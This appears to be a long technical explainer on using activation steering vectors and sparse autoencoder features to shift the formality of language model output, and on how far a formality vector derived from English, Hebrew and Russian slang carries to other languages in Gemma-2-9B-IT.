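# Steering the formality of language model output with activation vectors, and how far it carries across languages

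## Register in language, and how adding a vector changes a model's output

A register is the variety of a language that a speaker chooses for a situation, such as casual talk among friends or official writing. The message can stay nearly the same while the register changes. For example, a user of the forum Yahoo Answers wrote "Gotta see both sides of the story", and a crowdworker asked to make the sentence formal rewrote it as "You have to consider both sides of the story". Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, collected about 110,000 such pairs to train programs that rewrite text in another style.

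A language model can produce either version, and the usual way to get one is to ask for it. Researchers can also make the output more casual or more formal by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal activations while it writes. It is less clear what happens when they derive the vector from English text and apply it while the model writes Japanese.

### Register, formality, slang and politeness

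Formality is where a text falls on a scale from casual to formal. Rao and Tetreault had people rate sentences from −3 (very informal) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (very formal), and trained a classifier on ratings of this kind. In the entertainment and music part of their corpus, the classifier gave the original sentences an average score of −1.06 and their formal rewrites 0.12. "Formal" in such data therefore often means close to neutral, and less formal than legal prose.

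Register covers more than formality. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of research on automatic rewriting, treats formality and politeness as separate registers. It also distinguishes register, which depends on the people and the situation, from genre, which sorts texts into kinds such as novels and manuals. An academic paper and a sonnet, for example, can both use a formal register. According to the survey, scholars do not agree on where register ends and genre begins. Most steering studies avoid the question by scoring only formality.

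Slang is informal, often in-group vocabulary, and it is only one sign of informal register. "Gotta see both sides of the story" contains little or no slang, but the contraction and the missing subject make it casual. In a sample of rewrites that Rao and Tetreault examined by hand, the workers had rephrased something in 47% of cases, corrected capital letters in 46% and changed punctuation in 40%. In "That movie was straight fire", an example from the most direct study of register steering across languages, the casual tone comes from the vocabulary, and "fire" also has an ordinary literal sense. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, describe slang as short-lived vocabulary and informal register as a broad and stable way of communicating, which often shows in looser syntax more than in single words. The difference matters for their own work because they looked for their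 vector in slang and then measured formality.

Registers are divided differently in other languages. French speakers distinguish a *soutenu* register for legal documents, literature and marked respect, a *courant* one for everyday dealings, and a *familier* one for friends and family, which includes slang. *In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?* (2023) classes both *courant* and *familier* as informal, so even a neutral French sentence can count as informal there. Speakers can also mark formality through grammar. Spanish speakers choose between *tú* and *usted* for "you" (linguists call this a T/V distinction), and Japanese and Korean speakers choose among honorifics, word forms and verb endings that mark respect or social distance.

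Politeness also differs from formality, since a person can be helpful in casual language and rude in careful language. Srinivasan and Choi (2022), in *TyDiP*, trained a classifier to recognise polite requests and ran it on informal sentences and their formal rewrites. It labelled "Hey, I'm in NYC I'll help you out if your around!" polite and "Why do they attempt to sound British?" impolite, although the second sentence is the formal version in its pair. Across the English pairs, the classifier gave both versions the same label 81% of the time. It gave the formal version a higher probability of being polite in 68% of pairs, so the two properties are related, but politeness in these judgments depended mostly on what was being offered or asked. The figures are somewhat weaker evidence because the labels come from a classifier and not from people, but the examples show the difference without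 relying on those labels.

### The residual stream and the steering vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, predicts the next token, appends it to the text and repeats. Each token enters as a vector of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and, through a mechanism called attention, from the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, it has 1,600 numbers for each token. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

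Because the layers work by addition, a researcher can add something as well. A steering vector is a vector that goes into the residual stream during generation to shift the output in a chosen way:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one token after a chosen layer, and v is the steering vector, which has as many entries as h. The coefficient α is a single number that sets how strongly v is added and with which sign. The next layer receives h' in place of h, so it and every layer above it compute from the altered stream. The model's weights don't change.

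Kialy and colleagues applied this formula to Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open-weight Google model with about nine billion parameters. In their main experiment, they added the vector after layer 20, at every token the model generated. They had scaled v to length one, so the size of α is the distance the stream moves. Their vector points towards informal language, so a positive α makes the output more casual and a negative α makes it more formal. At zero, the model behaves as usual. Given the opening "Yo, that party was...", the model continued with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" under formal steering and "LIT last night!" under informal steering. The choice of sign is arbitrary; if they had used −v as their vector, a positive α would have made the output more formal.

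In practice, α has an upper limit. Kialy and colleagues measured coherence by perplexity, which is high when a language model rates a text as improbable. The output stayed coherent for α between −150 and 100, but perplexity rose sharply above 100. Steering that is too weak doesn't change the choice of words, and steering that is too strong makes the text incoherent, so researchers have to find the usable range and the right layer by trial and error.

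They also have to decide at which tokens to add the vector. Adding it at one token affects later ones, because attention carries its effects forward and because each altered word becomes part of the text that the model continues. Some methods therefore add the vector only at the start, while Kialy and colleagues added it again at every step.

Prompting changes the text the model reads, fine-tuning changes its weights through further training, and steering changes its activations while it runs. The prompt and weights stay the same during steering, so setting α to zero undoes the effect. Steering requires access to the activations, which a chat window does not provide.

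In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to nudge a model's activations towards a desired kind of text. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether adding a single vector could make a small, unaltered GPT-2 write a particular sentence. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the target sentence as probable as they could. Vectors added at the sixth or seventh of the twelve layers reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, even when added only at the first step, but those added just before the output nearly always failed. Subtracting the average vector for negative restaurant reviews from the average for positive ones gave a direction for sentiment. With a multiplier of 1, "the desserts were very bland" stayed unchanged, and at 1.5 the desserts became "very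 tasty", though high multipliers often made the model repeat itself. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, found their vectors without gradient descent. They ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added the difference while the model processed a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Their coefficients were typically below 15 because they multiplied a raw difference of activations, not a vector of length one. Coefficients from different papers are therefore not comparable.

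### Sparse autoencoders

A subtraction such as "Love" minus "Hate" yields a vector that works, but a reader cannot tell from its numbers what else it contains. Selecting single neurons (the individual units inside a layer) that respond to informal text tends not to solve this problem. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

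A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, give the standard form, with one formula for encoding and one for decoding:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The input x is the residual stream at one token. The matrix W_enc and the offset b_enc turn it into a long list f with one activation value per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The second formula rebuilds an approximation x̂ of x from that list. Training brings x̂ close to x and, in the original design, also penalises the total activation of the features, which drives most of the values to zero. Other designs keep only the K largest values, or zero out everything below a learned threshold.

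The list f is much longer than x. The autoencoders that Kialy and colleagues used have 131,072 features for each layer. With so many features, a concept can have one mostly to itself, and because few features are active at once, a researcher can collect the texts that activate a given feature and see what they have in common. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, Wong and colleagues found features that respond strongly to text in one language, such as Polish or Portuguese, and hardly at all to text in the others they tested. Labeling features still takes work, because many of the features that were most active on a language's text were unrelated to the language and responded to things like punctuation and spacing.

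The decoding formula also explains how a feature can serve for steering. Each column of W_dec belongs to one feature, and this column is the feature's decoder vector, d. Written out, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ...

If the activation of feature 2 rises by α, x̂ changes by exactly αd₂. Adding αd₂ to the residual stream is therefore the same step as h' = h + αv, with the decoder vector d₂ as v, and amounts to turning the feature up by hand. Subtracting a multiple of d₂ amounts to turning the feature down, but only until its activation reaches zero, since it cannot go lower. Strong formal steering along −d₂, where d₂ belongs to an informal feature, therefore does more than remove informality, because it moves the residual stream to a point that no activation of this feature could produce.

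### What counts as an unseen language

A source language is one whose texts researchers used to derive the steering vector. Kialy and colleagues used English, Hebrew and Russian. A held-out language is one they did not use to derive the vector, and their study had six: German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic. Zero-shot transfer means the vector has its intended effect in a held-out language without any adjustment.

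Kialy and colleagues also use the phrase "unseen languages" for the six languages, which were absent from the data that produced the vector. Gemma did encounter these languages in training. The paper does not list Gemma's training languages, but about 90% of the steered completions stayed in the language of the prompt, and a model cannot continue an Amharic sentence in Amharic without having learned some of the language.

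In this field, "zero-shot" commonly means that a model was given no labels for the task in the target language, even if it was trained on plenty of text in that language. Srinivasan and Choi, for example, reported zero-shot transfer of politeness classification using a model whose original training covered all nine of their target languages, including Korean and Tamil. They trained it further on politeness labels in English only, and it then classified requests in the nine languages with an average accuracy of 81%, where guessing would give 50%.

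The same holds for steering, which limits what a successful transfer can show. When steering along v makes the model's Thai more casual, the model learned that casual Thai from the Thai text in its training data, and the vector only has to trigger it. Transfer is therefore good evidence that a direction found with three languages is connected, inside this one model, to informal wording in a fourth. It is not evidence that the model could work out how to write casually in a language it wasn't trained on, and it is only weak evidence about whether human languages share a common notion of informality.

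Transfer also doesn't show where the connection between languages comes from. The model may have formed a general representation of informal talk, or it may rely on English, in which case the vector would work in Thai because the model links Thai to English. Kialy and colleagues allow that their shared features may act partly as an "English-anchored hub". A language missing from the training data would be a stricter test of generality, but the model couldn't write in it, so there would be no output to score.

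## Deriving a formality direction from contrasting examples

The simplest way to find a steering vector for informal language is to run the model on informal and formal texts, then subtract its mean activation on the formal texts from its mean activation on the informal ones. This difference-of-means method needs labelled texts and access to the activations, but no training.

### The calculation, step by step

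A researcher collects a set of informal texts and a set of formal ones, feeds each text to the model and records the residual stream at one layer. Because the stream holds a separate vector for every token, the researcher also has to pick a position. Many use the last token, since attention has by then brought in information from the whole text. Averaging the recorded vectors gives one mean for each set, and subtracting the means gives a direction:

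d = μ_informal − μ_formal

Each activation reflects not only the formality of its text but also other features, such as its subject, the names in it and the way it ends. Averaging over many texts evens out most of what is peculiar to single texts, and the subtraction removes what the two sets have in common. Dividing d by its length ‖d‖ gives a vector v of length one, which the researcher adds during generation as before, with h' = h + αv.

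Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers. Suppose also, though no real model is this tidy, that the first number rose with casual wording, the second with talk about films and the third with the length of the text. The researcher has two informal texts, one about a film and one about a bank, and a formal rewrite of each:

| Subject | Informal text | Formal rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Film | (6, 5, 1) | (1, 5, 4) |
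| Bank | (4, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 6) |
| Mean | (5, 3, 2) | (1, 3, 5) |

The difference is d = (5, 3, 2) − (1, 3, 5) = (4, 0, −3). Dividing d by its length, √(16 + 0 + 9) = 5, gives v = (0.8, 0, −0.6). If the stream at some token is h = (2, 4, 4), steering with α = 5 moves it to (6, 4, 1), which is more casual, and α = −5 moves it to (−2, 4, 7), which is more formal.

The film number doesn't change, because each set contains one text about a film and one about a bank. The length number changes because both formal rewrites are longer than their originals, so pushing towards informal language also pushes towards short texts. This side effect is visible in the example's vector, but a real model's vector has thousands of unlabelled numbers, so the researcher has to find such side effects in the output.

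### Style vectors

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, applied this method to whole collections of text. They used Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, which has 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. They took their styles from three English datasets: 542,000 Yelp restaurant reviews marked positive or negative, 5,000 Reddit comments sorted into six emotions, and 18,395 passages of Shakespeare with modern translations. They computed each style's vector by taking the mean for that style and subtracting the mean for all the other styles in the dataset. For example, the vector for joy was the mean for joy minus the mean for the other five emotions.

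For comparison, they also trained a vector for each sentence with the gradient-descent method of Subramani and colleagues, in up to 400 rounds, and averaged these vectors for each style. Training took about 150 hours per dataset and produced 470 usable vectors per layer for the reviews and 491 for the Shakespeare passages. Recording activations took at most eight hours per dataset and covered every text, and the resulting vectors steered the output more strongly.

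To test the vectors, Konen and colleagues wrote 50 factual prompts, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 subjective ones, such as "What do German bread rolls taste like?" They added the vectors at layers 18 to 20 and scored the answers with automatic classifiers for sentiment and emotion. The answers to subjective prompts shifted as the coefficient rose, while the answers to factual prompts hardly changed, which is reasonable because factual answers leave little room for sentiment or emotion. For comparison, they added an instruction to the prompt, such as to write the answer in a positive manner. These instructions had little effect on sentiment and a much larger effect on emotion.

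The study gave only examples for writing style. Steering a definition of happiness towards Shakespeare produced phrases such as "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow". The study didn't test formality or any language besides English, so it is more a precedent for the method than evidence about register.

Two years later, the same group tested whether people could notice the steering (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*). This time they used a variant of Llama 3 8B, derived emotion vectors from about 54,000 Reddit comments, and added them at every layer instead of three. They had 190 native English speakers rate the emotions in the outputs from 0 to 7. From no steering to the strongest setting, the average rating for disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and the rating for fear from 0.85 to 4.80. The rating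 for surprise did not rise (1.47 before, 1.18 after). Strong steering also made the texts harder to understand, and the group recommends a moderate setting. Readers as well as classifiers can therefore detect this kind of steering, at least for most emotions. These results don't show whether readers would notice a shift in formality equally well.

### What else the contrast picks up

The vector from the Yelp reviews captured a focus on food as well as sentiment. When Konen and colleagues steered towards positive answers and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the model described a day "filled with great food", with a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and varied dinners. Both the positive and negative reviews were about restaurants, so the subtraction should have cancelled the subject. It may not have done so because satisfied customers write more about the food and angry ones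 more about the service, but the paper doesn't test this.

Emotions that occur together are also hard to separate. When Diallo and colleagues steered towards anger, the classifier's score for anger rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its score for disgust rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Part of this may be classifier error, since the classifier's reported accuracy was 66%.

A formality vector can have the same problem. Suppose the researcher in the toy example had only the informal text about the film and the formal text about the bank. The difference would be (5, 4, −5), which scales to v = (0.62, 0.49, −0.62). Steering with α = 5 would then add about 2.5 to the film number, so the model would drift towards writing about films whenever it was steered to be casual. Informal texts from a forum full of complaints would also add negative sentiment to the vector, and texts chosen for their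 slang would make it favour particular slang words.

Researchers usually keep the subject the same in both sets by pairing each informal text with a formal version that has the same content. Pairing helps only by making the two sets match. It doesn't change the arithmetic, because the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two averages. Rao and Tetreault collected pairs of this kind, consisting of Yahoo Answers sentences and their rewrites.

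In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made the two examples in each pair as similar as they could. To study behaviours such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says, they wrote out each multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the letter of the sycophantic answer and once in the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activation at that letter, averaged the differences over many pairs, and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. "Contrastive activation addition" has since become a common name for adding a difference of means at a constant strength. Turner and colleagues had used the difference between a single pair of prompts, which is noisier than an average over hundreds of varied pairs.

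Even these pairs have an unwanted difference, the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separated by whether the prompt ended in A or B. If the sycophantic answer were always A, the vector would also push the model towards the letter A, so the sycophantic answer has to be A for some questions and B for others.

A pair of contrasting sentences can't completely isolate formality, because making a sentence formal changes many of its words. For example, "Gotta see both sides of the story" has seven words and its formal rewrite has nine. *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (Lai, Hangya and Fraser, 2024) gives the pair "Sorry about that." and "I apologize for the inconvenience caused." Both apologise, but the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings is only 0.447, where 1 means the embeddings point the same way. The formal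 version is longer and mentions an inconvenience that the informal one doesn't.

Pairing can't remove anything that changes in the same direction in most pairs. In the Yahoo Answers data, this includes punctuation and capital letters, which the crowdworkers often corrected, and probably some politeness, which Srinivasan and Choi found to be related to formality. Correct capitalisation is arguably part of formal English, but Japanese, Hindi, Thai and Amharic have no capital letters, so a vector from English pairs that largely encoded capitalisation would have little to change in those languages.

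### Switching off neurons instead of adding a vector

Lai and colleagues looked for single neurons that respond to a style. They ran Llama 3 8B on texts in two styles, listed the most active neurons for each, and dropped from the lists every neuron that appeared on both. When the model rewrote an informal sentence formally, they set the remaining "informal" neurons to zero. Dropping the shared neurons was important because an existing selection method gave lists that overlapped heavily, as one would expect from superposition. The overlap was nearly 95% for the "democratic" and "republican" styles in a politics benchmark.

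Switching neurons off also made the text less fluent, raising perplexity from 92.5 to 104.2 when the model rewrote informal text as formal. To correct this, Lai and colleagues added a second step that compares word probabilities at different layers near the output and adjusts the model's choice of words. With both steps, perplexity was 90.8, slightly better than the unaltered model's.

The gains on formality were small. A classifier accepted 80.0% of formal rewrites without the method and 80.8% with it. For informal rewrites, the figures were 11.2% and 14.4%. The gap between formal and informal rewrites is much larger than the effect of the method. Lai and colleagues attribute such gaps to training data that is mostly polite, neutral or formal. They also found that the model often copied the input unchanged.

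Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, found a similar imbalance using differences of means. They computed one vector per layer from 900 examples of a property and 900 counterexamples, and tested nine models. Their score, out of 100, combines a language model's ratings of the answer's register and relevance. On average, steering towards formal language scored 98.2, and asking for it in the prompt scored 99.2. These scores are weak evidence for either method, because chat models tend to write formally anyway. Informal language is the harder test, and there steering averaged 48.1 and prompting 41.5. Results varied widely between models, however, and on Llama 3.1 8B informal steering scored only 10.5, below the 16.3 for prompting.

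### Imitating a translator

It is easy to ask a model for a formal answer because the word "formal" describes the style, but a translator's personal style usually has no name, so someone who wants the model to imitate it has to supply examples. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, using novels translated into English from seven languages, including *Pinocchio* and *Crime and Punishment*. Each novel had two professional translations. One translator of *Pinocchio* wrote "The sea plays funny tricks" where the other wrote "The sea makes extraordinary changes".

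They first trained classifiers to tell the two translators and a machine translation apart, to check that there was a difference to imitate. The classifiers were right 86% of the time on average, ranging from 77% for the Japanese novel to 99% for the Chinese one. They then gave each steering method 20 example passages. The difference of means was the average activation for the translator's versions minus the average for the model's own translations, so the source text stayed roughly constant. The other steering methods were a small trained intervention (ReFT in the table) and a set of sparse autoencoder features. The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the desired translator.

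| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a translation | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Description of the style in the prompt | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Difference of means | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ReFT | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

No method was best on all three models. The difference of means did about as well as a written description on the two Gemma models and better than 20 examples on Llama. An automatic measure of translation quality stayed between 0.67 and 0.73 throughout, so the imitation did little harm to quality. The imitation was far from complete, since even the best result was a probability of 0.38.

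Steering was faster than prompting with examples. Gemma 2 9B produced about 25 tokens per second when steered with the difference of means and about 17 with 20 examples in the prompt, because the examples made the prompt much longer. Steering uses the examples only once, to compute the vector.

Scalena and colleagues also asked whether steering and prompting work similarly inside the model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict from prompted runs whether the translation would come out in a human style, then applied it to runs steered with autoencoder features. In Gemma 2 2B, the probe gave an average probability of 0.94 where steering had changed the output to a human style and 0.07 where it had failed to. Because the probe predicted the success of steering after training only on prompted runs, the two methods probably move the activations in similar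 directions, at least as far as the probe can measure. The test didn't include the difference of means.

### Choosing the layer

A probe can also help choose the layer. Konen and colleagues found that probes could classify reviews as positive or negative very well from the third layer onwards and almost perfectly at layers 18 to 20. In Gemma 2, the best probes for human translation style were at layer 13 of the 2B model and layer 21 of the 9B model. In the same 9B model, Kialy and colleagues used the adjacent layer, layer 20, for informal language.

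But a probe can detect information at a layer where the model doesn't use it. It is safer to add the vector at each layer in turn and measure the output, as Panickssery and colleagues did. For all the behaviours they tested, the effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7B version of Llama 2 and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. Turner and colleagues did the same in GPT-2-XL with a vector for weddings. It had some effect at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6, and became less effective after that. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The best layer therefore depends on the model and perhaps on the property, though it is usually not at the very start or near the end.

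A common explanation for why steering works best in the middle layers is that early layers still deal mostly with single words, while a vector added near the output leaves too few layers to act on it. Lai and colleagues found most of the style-specific neurons in the last few layers, which seems to conflict with this explanation. The two findings are compatible if the late neurons determine whether the model uses casual or formal words, and a vector added in the middle layers affects those neurons through the layers in between.

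Gurgurov and colleagues steered at every layer instead of choosing one. One reason they give is that later layers can partly undo a change made earlier. However, the changes add up across layers, so each has to be smaller than it would be if they steered at only one.

### Choosing the coefficient

The usable coefficient depends on how many layers receive the vector and on the norms of the vector and the residual stream. Konen and colleagues used values around 1 at three layers. Diallo and colleagues, who steered all layers, settled on about 0.15 and found that the text often became incoherent above 0.35. Both scaled a raw difference vector, whose norm varies with the model and the texts.

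A steering coefficient of 150 has had quite different effects even within the Gemma 2 family. Scalena and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with autoencoder features and chose a coefficient of 5; quality fell once the coefficient reached about 10. At higher values, up to 150, the output was mostly nonsense, although for some languages the classifier gave a very high probability that a human translator had written it. Kialy and colleagues still got coherent text when they steered the 9B model towards formal language at 150, but their vector had length one, unlike the one Scalena and colleagues used.

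For comparing models, the useful quantity is the length of the push relative to the length of the residual stream:

relative push = |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

This ratio matters because the layers of these models rescale the stream to a standard size before processing it. Their input therefore depends on the direction of h + αv, and adding an αv of a given length changes the direction of a short h more than that of a long one.

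Gurgurov and colleagues report the median length of the unsteered residual stream for five model families, along with the coefficients they tried with unit-length vectors at every layer. The last column shows 150 divided by the median length.

| Model family | Median length of the stream | Coefficients tried at every layer | A push of 150, relative to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 6.2 | 0.1 to 0.25 | about 24 times |
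| Llama | 11.4 to 11.9 | 0.25 to 1 | about 13 times |
| Aya | 43.5 | 0.25 to 1 | about 3.4 times |
| Qwen | 66.0 to 100.2 | 2 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.3 times |
| Gemma 2 | 203.3 to 307.3 | 4 to 16 | 0.5 to 0.7 times |

In Gemma 2, a push of 150 is roughly half to three quarters as long as the residual stream. If the steering vector is at right angles to the stream, the push turns the stream by about 26 to 36 degrees. This is a large change, but it preserves much of the original direction, which is consistent with the coherent text that Kialy and colleagues obtained. In a Llama model, the same push would be about 13 times as long as the stream and would turn it by more than 85 degrees, leaving almost nothing of what the model had computed. Matching Gemma 2's relative push in Llama would require a coefficient of roughly 6 to 9.

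These figures are approximate because the medians cover all layers, whereas Kialy and colleagues steered only at layer 20, and the residual stream generally grows longer with depth. The range for Gemma 2 also combines a 2B and a 9B model. A more exact figure would require measuring the stream's length at layer 20 of the 9B model as it wrote the steered texts.

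## Finding informal-register features with sparse autoencoders

A difference of means includes everything that separates two sets of texts, even incidental differences such as length. A sparse autoencoder splits the same activations into features, so a researcher can pick only the few that respond to informal language. Kialy and colleagues did this in Gemma-2-9B-IT with texts in English, Hebrew and Russian, and kept only the features that responded to slang in all three languages.

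### One word, two uses

Kialy and colleagues chose words that have both a literal and a slang use, because comparing sentences full of slang with ordinary ones would mostly turn up features for particular words, such as "dude", rather than for register in general. "Sick" is literal in "I think I better go home before I'm sick" and slang in "My car's got fresh 20's, they look sick!" They recorded the residual stream at the target word and ran it through the autoencoder. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the activation at "sick" in the second sentence reflects the car and its new wheels but nothing after it.

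All the sentences came from human writing, such as subtitles and social media posts. Some already had labels, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the rest as slang or literal. In small samples that the team also labelled by hand, 96% of the English instances and 92% of the Hebrew instances that the model labelled as slang were slang. The paper doesn't report this figure for Russian. Of the 8,621 instances, ten received no clear label, all of them in English.

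| | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 2,835 | 4,527 | 1,259 |
| Slang | 968 | 1,776 | 538 |
| Literal | 1,857 | 2,751 | 721 |
| Different target words | 130 | 18 | 15 |
| Share of slang instances from the five most frequent words | 22.6% | 78.5% | 58% |

Both sets use the same words, but a word's meaning can differ between them. "Sick" is praise in one sentence and an illness in the other. The word for "bomb", which can be a compliment in both Hebrew and Russian, is among the five most frequent slang targets in each language. A feature for strong praise could therefore be mistaken for a feature for slang. Kialy and colleagues accept that the two uses can differ in topic, emotion and social stance, and they describe their features as strongly associated with informal register, not as independent of content.

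The literal sentences aren't formal either. For example, "I think I better go home before I'm sick" is casual English. The data contrast slang with everyday language and contain no deliberate sample of formal writing, so steering towards formal language with a vector from these data is an extrapolation. A vector from the Yahoo Answers pairs would be derived partly from formal text.

### Scoring each feature

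For every feature, Kialy and colleagues calculated how much more often it was active on slang than on literal uses:

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

A feature counts as active if its value is above zero. The two probabilities are simply the shares of slang and literal instances on which that happens. At layer 20, feature 35440 had the highest average score across the three languages:

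| Language | Active on slang | Active on literal | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.9% | 7.8% | 52.1 points |
| Hebrew | 24.0% | 2.8% | 21.2 points |
| Russian | 28.8% | 1.3% | 27.5 points |
| Average | | | 33.6 points |

Given the number of instances in each language, these rates imply that about five in six of the feature's activations fell on slang, but that it missed almost two thirds of the slang. No single feature covers informal language, which is a reason to combine several.

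The score does not measure how strongly a feature is active, so Δ would be zero for a feature with a value of 1 on every literal use and 50 on every slang use.

Pooling all the words in a language causes a more serious problem. Suppose "bomb" appeared 90 times as slang and 10 times literally, while "off" appeared 10 times as slang and 90 times literally. A feature that responded to every "bomb" and no "off" would be active on 90% of the slang uses and 10% of the literal ones. Its Δ would be 80 points, even though it couldn't distinguish slang from literal use. Calculating Δ for each word and then averaging would give this feature a score of zero. Because Kialy and colleagues pooled the instances, their design fully controls for word identity only if every word has about the same ratio of slang to literal uses.

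### The features that three languages share

Kialy and colleagues took the top 100 features by Δ in each language and kept those that appeared on all three lists. This left 9 features at layer 9 and 10 at layer 20. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so the two sets have no features in common. At each layer, over 200 features appeared on only one list. By this measure, most of the features that distinguish slang from literal use in the model are specific to one language.

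The intersection leaves out features that have a high Δ in only some of the languages. Feature 115163 had the highest Δ of any layer-20 feature in Hebrew (22.1 points) and the third highest in Russian (37.9 points), but it didn't make the final set because its Δ in English was zero.

Kialy and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether nine or ten shared features could turn up by chance. They shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language, recalculated every Δ, made new top-100 lists and counted the overlap, and repeated this 10,000 times. Shuffling breaks each feature's connection with the labels but leaves its overall activity unchanged. This matters because most features are inactive on any given text, and the few that are often active are much more likely to reach a top-100 list through noise alone. Three lists drawn at random from all 131,072 features would share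 only about 0.00006 features on average, but that baseline is too low because it ignores these differences in activity. The shuffled lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than 7. The observed overlaps exceed that maximum at both layers, so the probability of getting them from random labels is below 1 in 10,000.

### Thousands of instances, few words

The permutation test assumes that instances are independent, but instances of the same word aren't. Hebrew has 1,776 slang instances, and five words supply 78.5% of them. If a feature responds to one of these words, it will be active hundreds of times, and each activation counts as separate evidence. For judging whether the feature would also respond to slang outside the list, the effective Hebrew sample size is closer to 18 than to 4,527.

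Shuffling labels across words also hides the problem with pooled scores. A feature that recognises a mostly-slang word loses its high Δ when the labels are shuffled this way, so its original Δ would look like an effect of slang itself. Shuffling labels only within each word would avoid this. Choosing the features with some of the words and measuring Δ on the others would be a stronger check.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many different slang words feature 35440 responds to. In English, the five most frequent words account for 22.6% of the slang instances, and no other word accounts for more than 2.9%. To be active on 59.9% of the slang, the feature must have responded to at least 18 different words. In Russian, where the two most frequent words account for 24.5%, it must have responded to at least three. In Hebrew, one word makes up 26.6% of the slang, so the feature's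 24.0% could come entirely from that word.

Requiring a feature to succeed in three languages offers some protection against selecting features for single words, because a feature for one Hebrew word would seldom rank highly in English and Russian too. But the target words overlap in meaning. The targets in all three languages include a word for "fire", for example, and a multilingual model may well have a feature for fire that responds in each. Feature 35440 is unlikely to be tied to a single meaning like this, given its range in English. The evidence is weaker for the features at the bottom of the layer-20 set, whose average Δ is only 9 to 11 points.

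### Directions and vocabulary

Besides analyzing when the features are active, Kialy and colleagues compared their decoder vectors. They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair in the shared set and divided the average by the set's average similarity to randomly chosen features. This ratio was 4.3 at layer 9 and 7.8 at layer 20, which suggests that the shared features form a cluster, and a tighter one at the deeper layer.

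The similarities behind these ratios are small in absolute terms. An earlier version of the paper, with slightly different figures, gives average cosine similarities of 0.065 at layer 9 and 0.126 at layer 20. A cosine of 0.126 corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees, so the features still point in mostly different directions. They are much more similar to each other than random features are, but they don't form a single direction for informality.

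To see which words a feature promotes, Kialy and colleagues passed its decoder vector through the model's final normalisation step and output matrix, which turn a residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens for feature 35440 were "dudes", "guys", "funky", "fellas" and "dude". The list for feature 93521, which ranked second in average Δ, began with "emojis", "vibes" and "swag". About half of the shared features produced clearly informal lists, while the rest produced lists with no recognisable theme.

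Nearly all the readable tokens were English, even for features that respond to slang only in other languages. Feature 115163, which had a Δ of zero in English, favoured "stuff", "stupid", "crazy" and "gonna". Feature 3598, which made the top 100 only in Russian, favoured "amazing", "fantastic", "good" and "VERY". The second list seems closer to enthusiasm than slang, which would fit the idea that some features respond to strong evaluation.

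Kialy and colleagues attribute the English words to a bias in the output matrix and use the lists only as a plausibility check. This is sensible because the projection skips the roughly twenty layers between layer 20 and the output. When the prompt is Russian, those layers may turn steering along the same direction into Russian words. About half of the features lean towards informal English vocabulary in the lists, but the lists can't establish what the features do during generation.

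### From ten features to one vector

Kialy and colleagues then averaged the decoder vectors of the ten layer-20 features and scaled the average to length one:

v = (d₁ + d₂ + ... + d₁₀) / ‖d₁ + d₂ + ... + d₁₀‖

They added this vector during generation. All ten features have equal weight in it, so feature 35440 (average Δ of 33.6 points) has the same weight as feature 46374 (9.2 points).

The more similar the features are to each other, the better their average represents them. If ten vectors of length one were at right angles to each other, v would have a cosine of 0.32 with each. The features' average similarity of 0.126 raises this to about 0.46, so v is only moderately similar to each feature.

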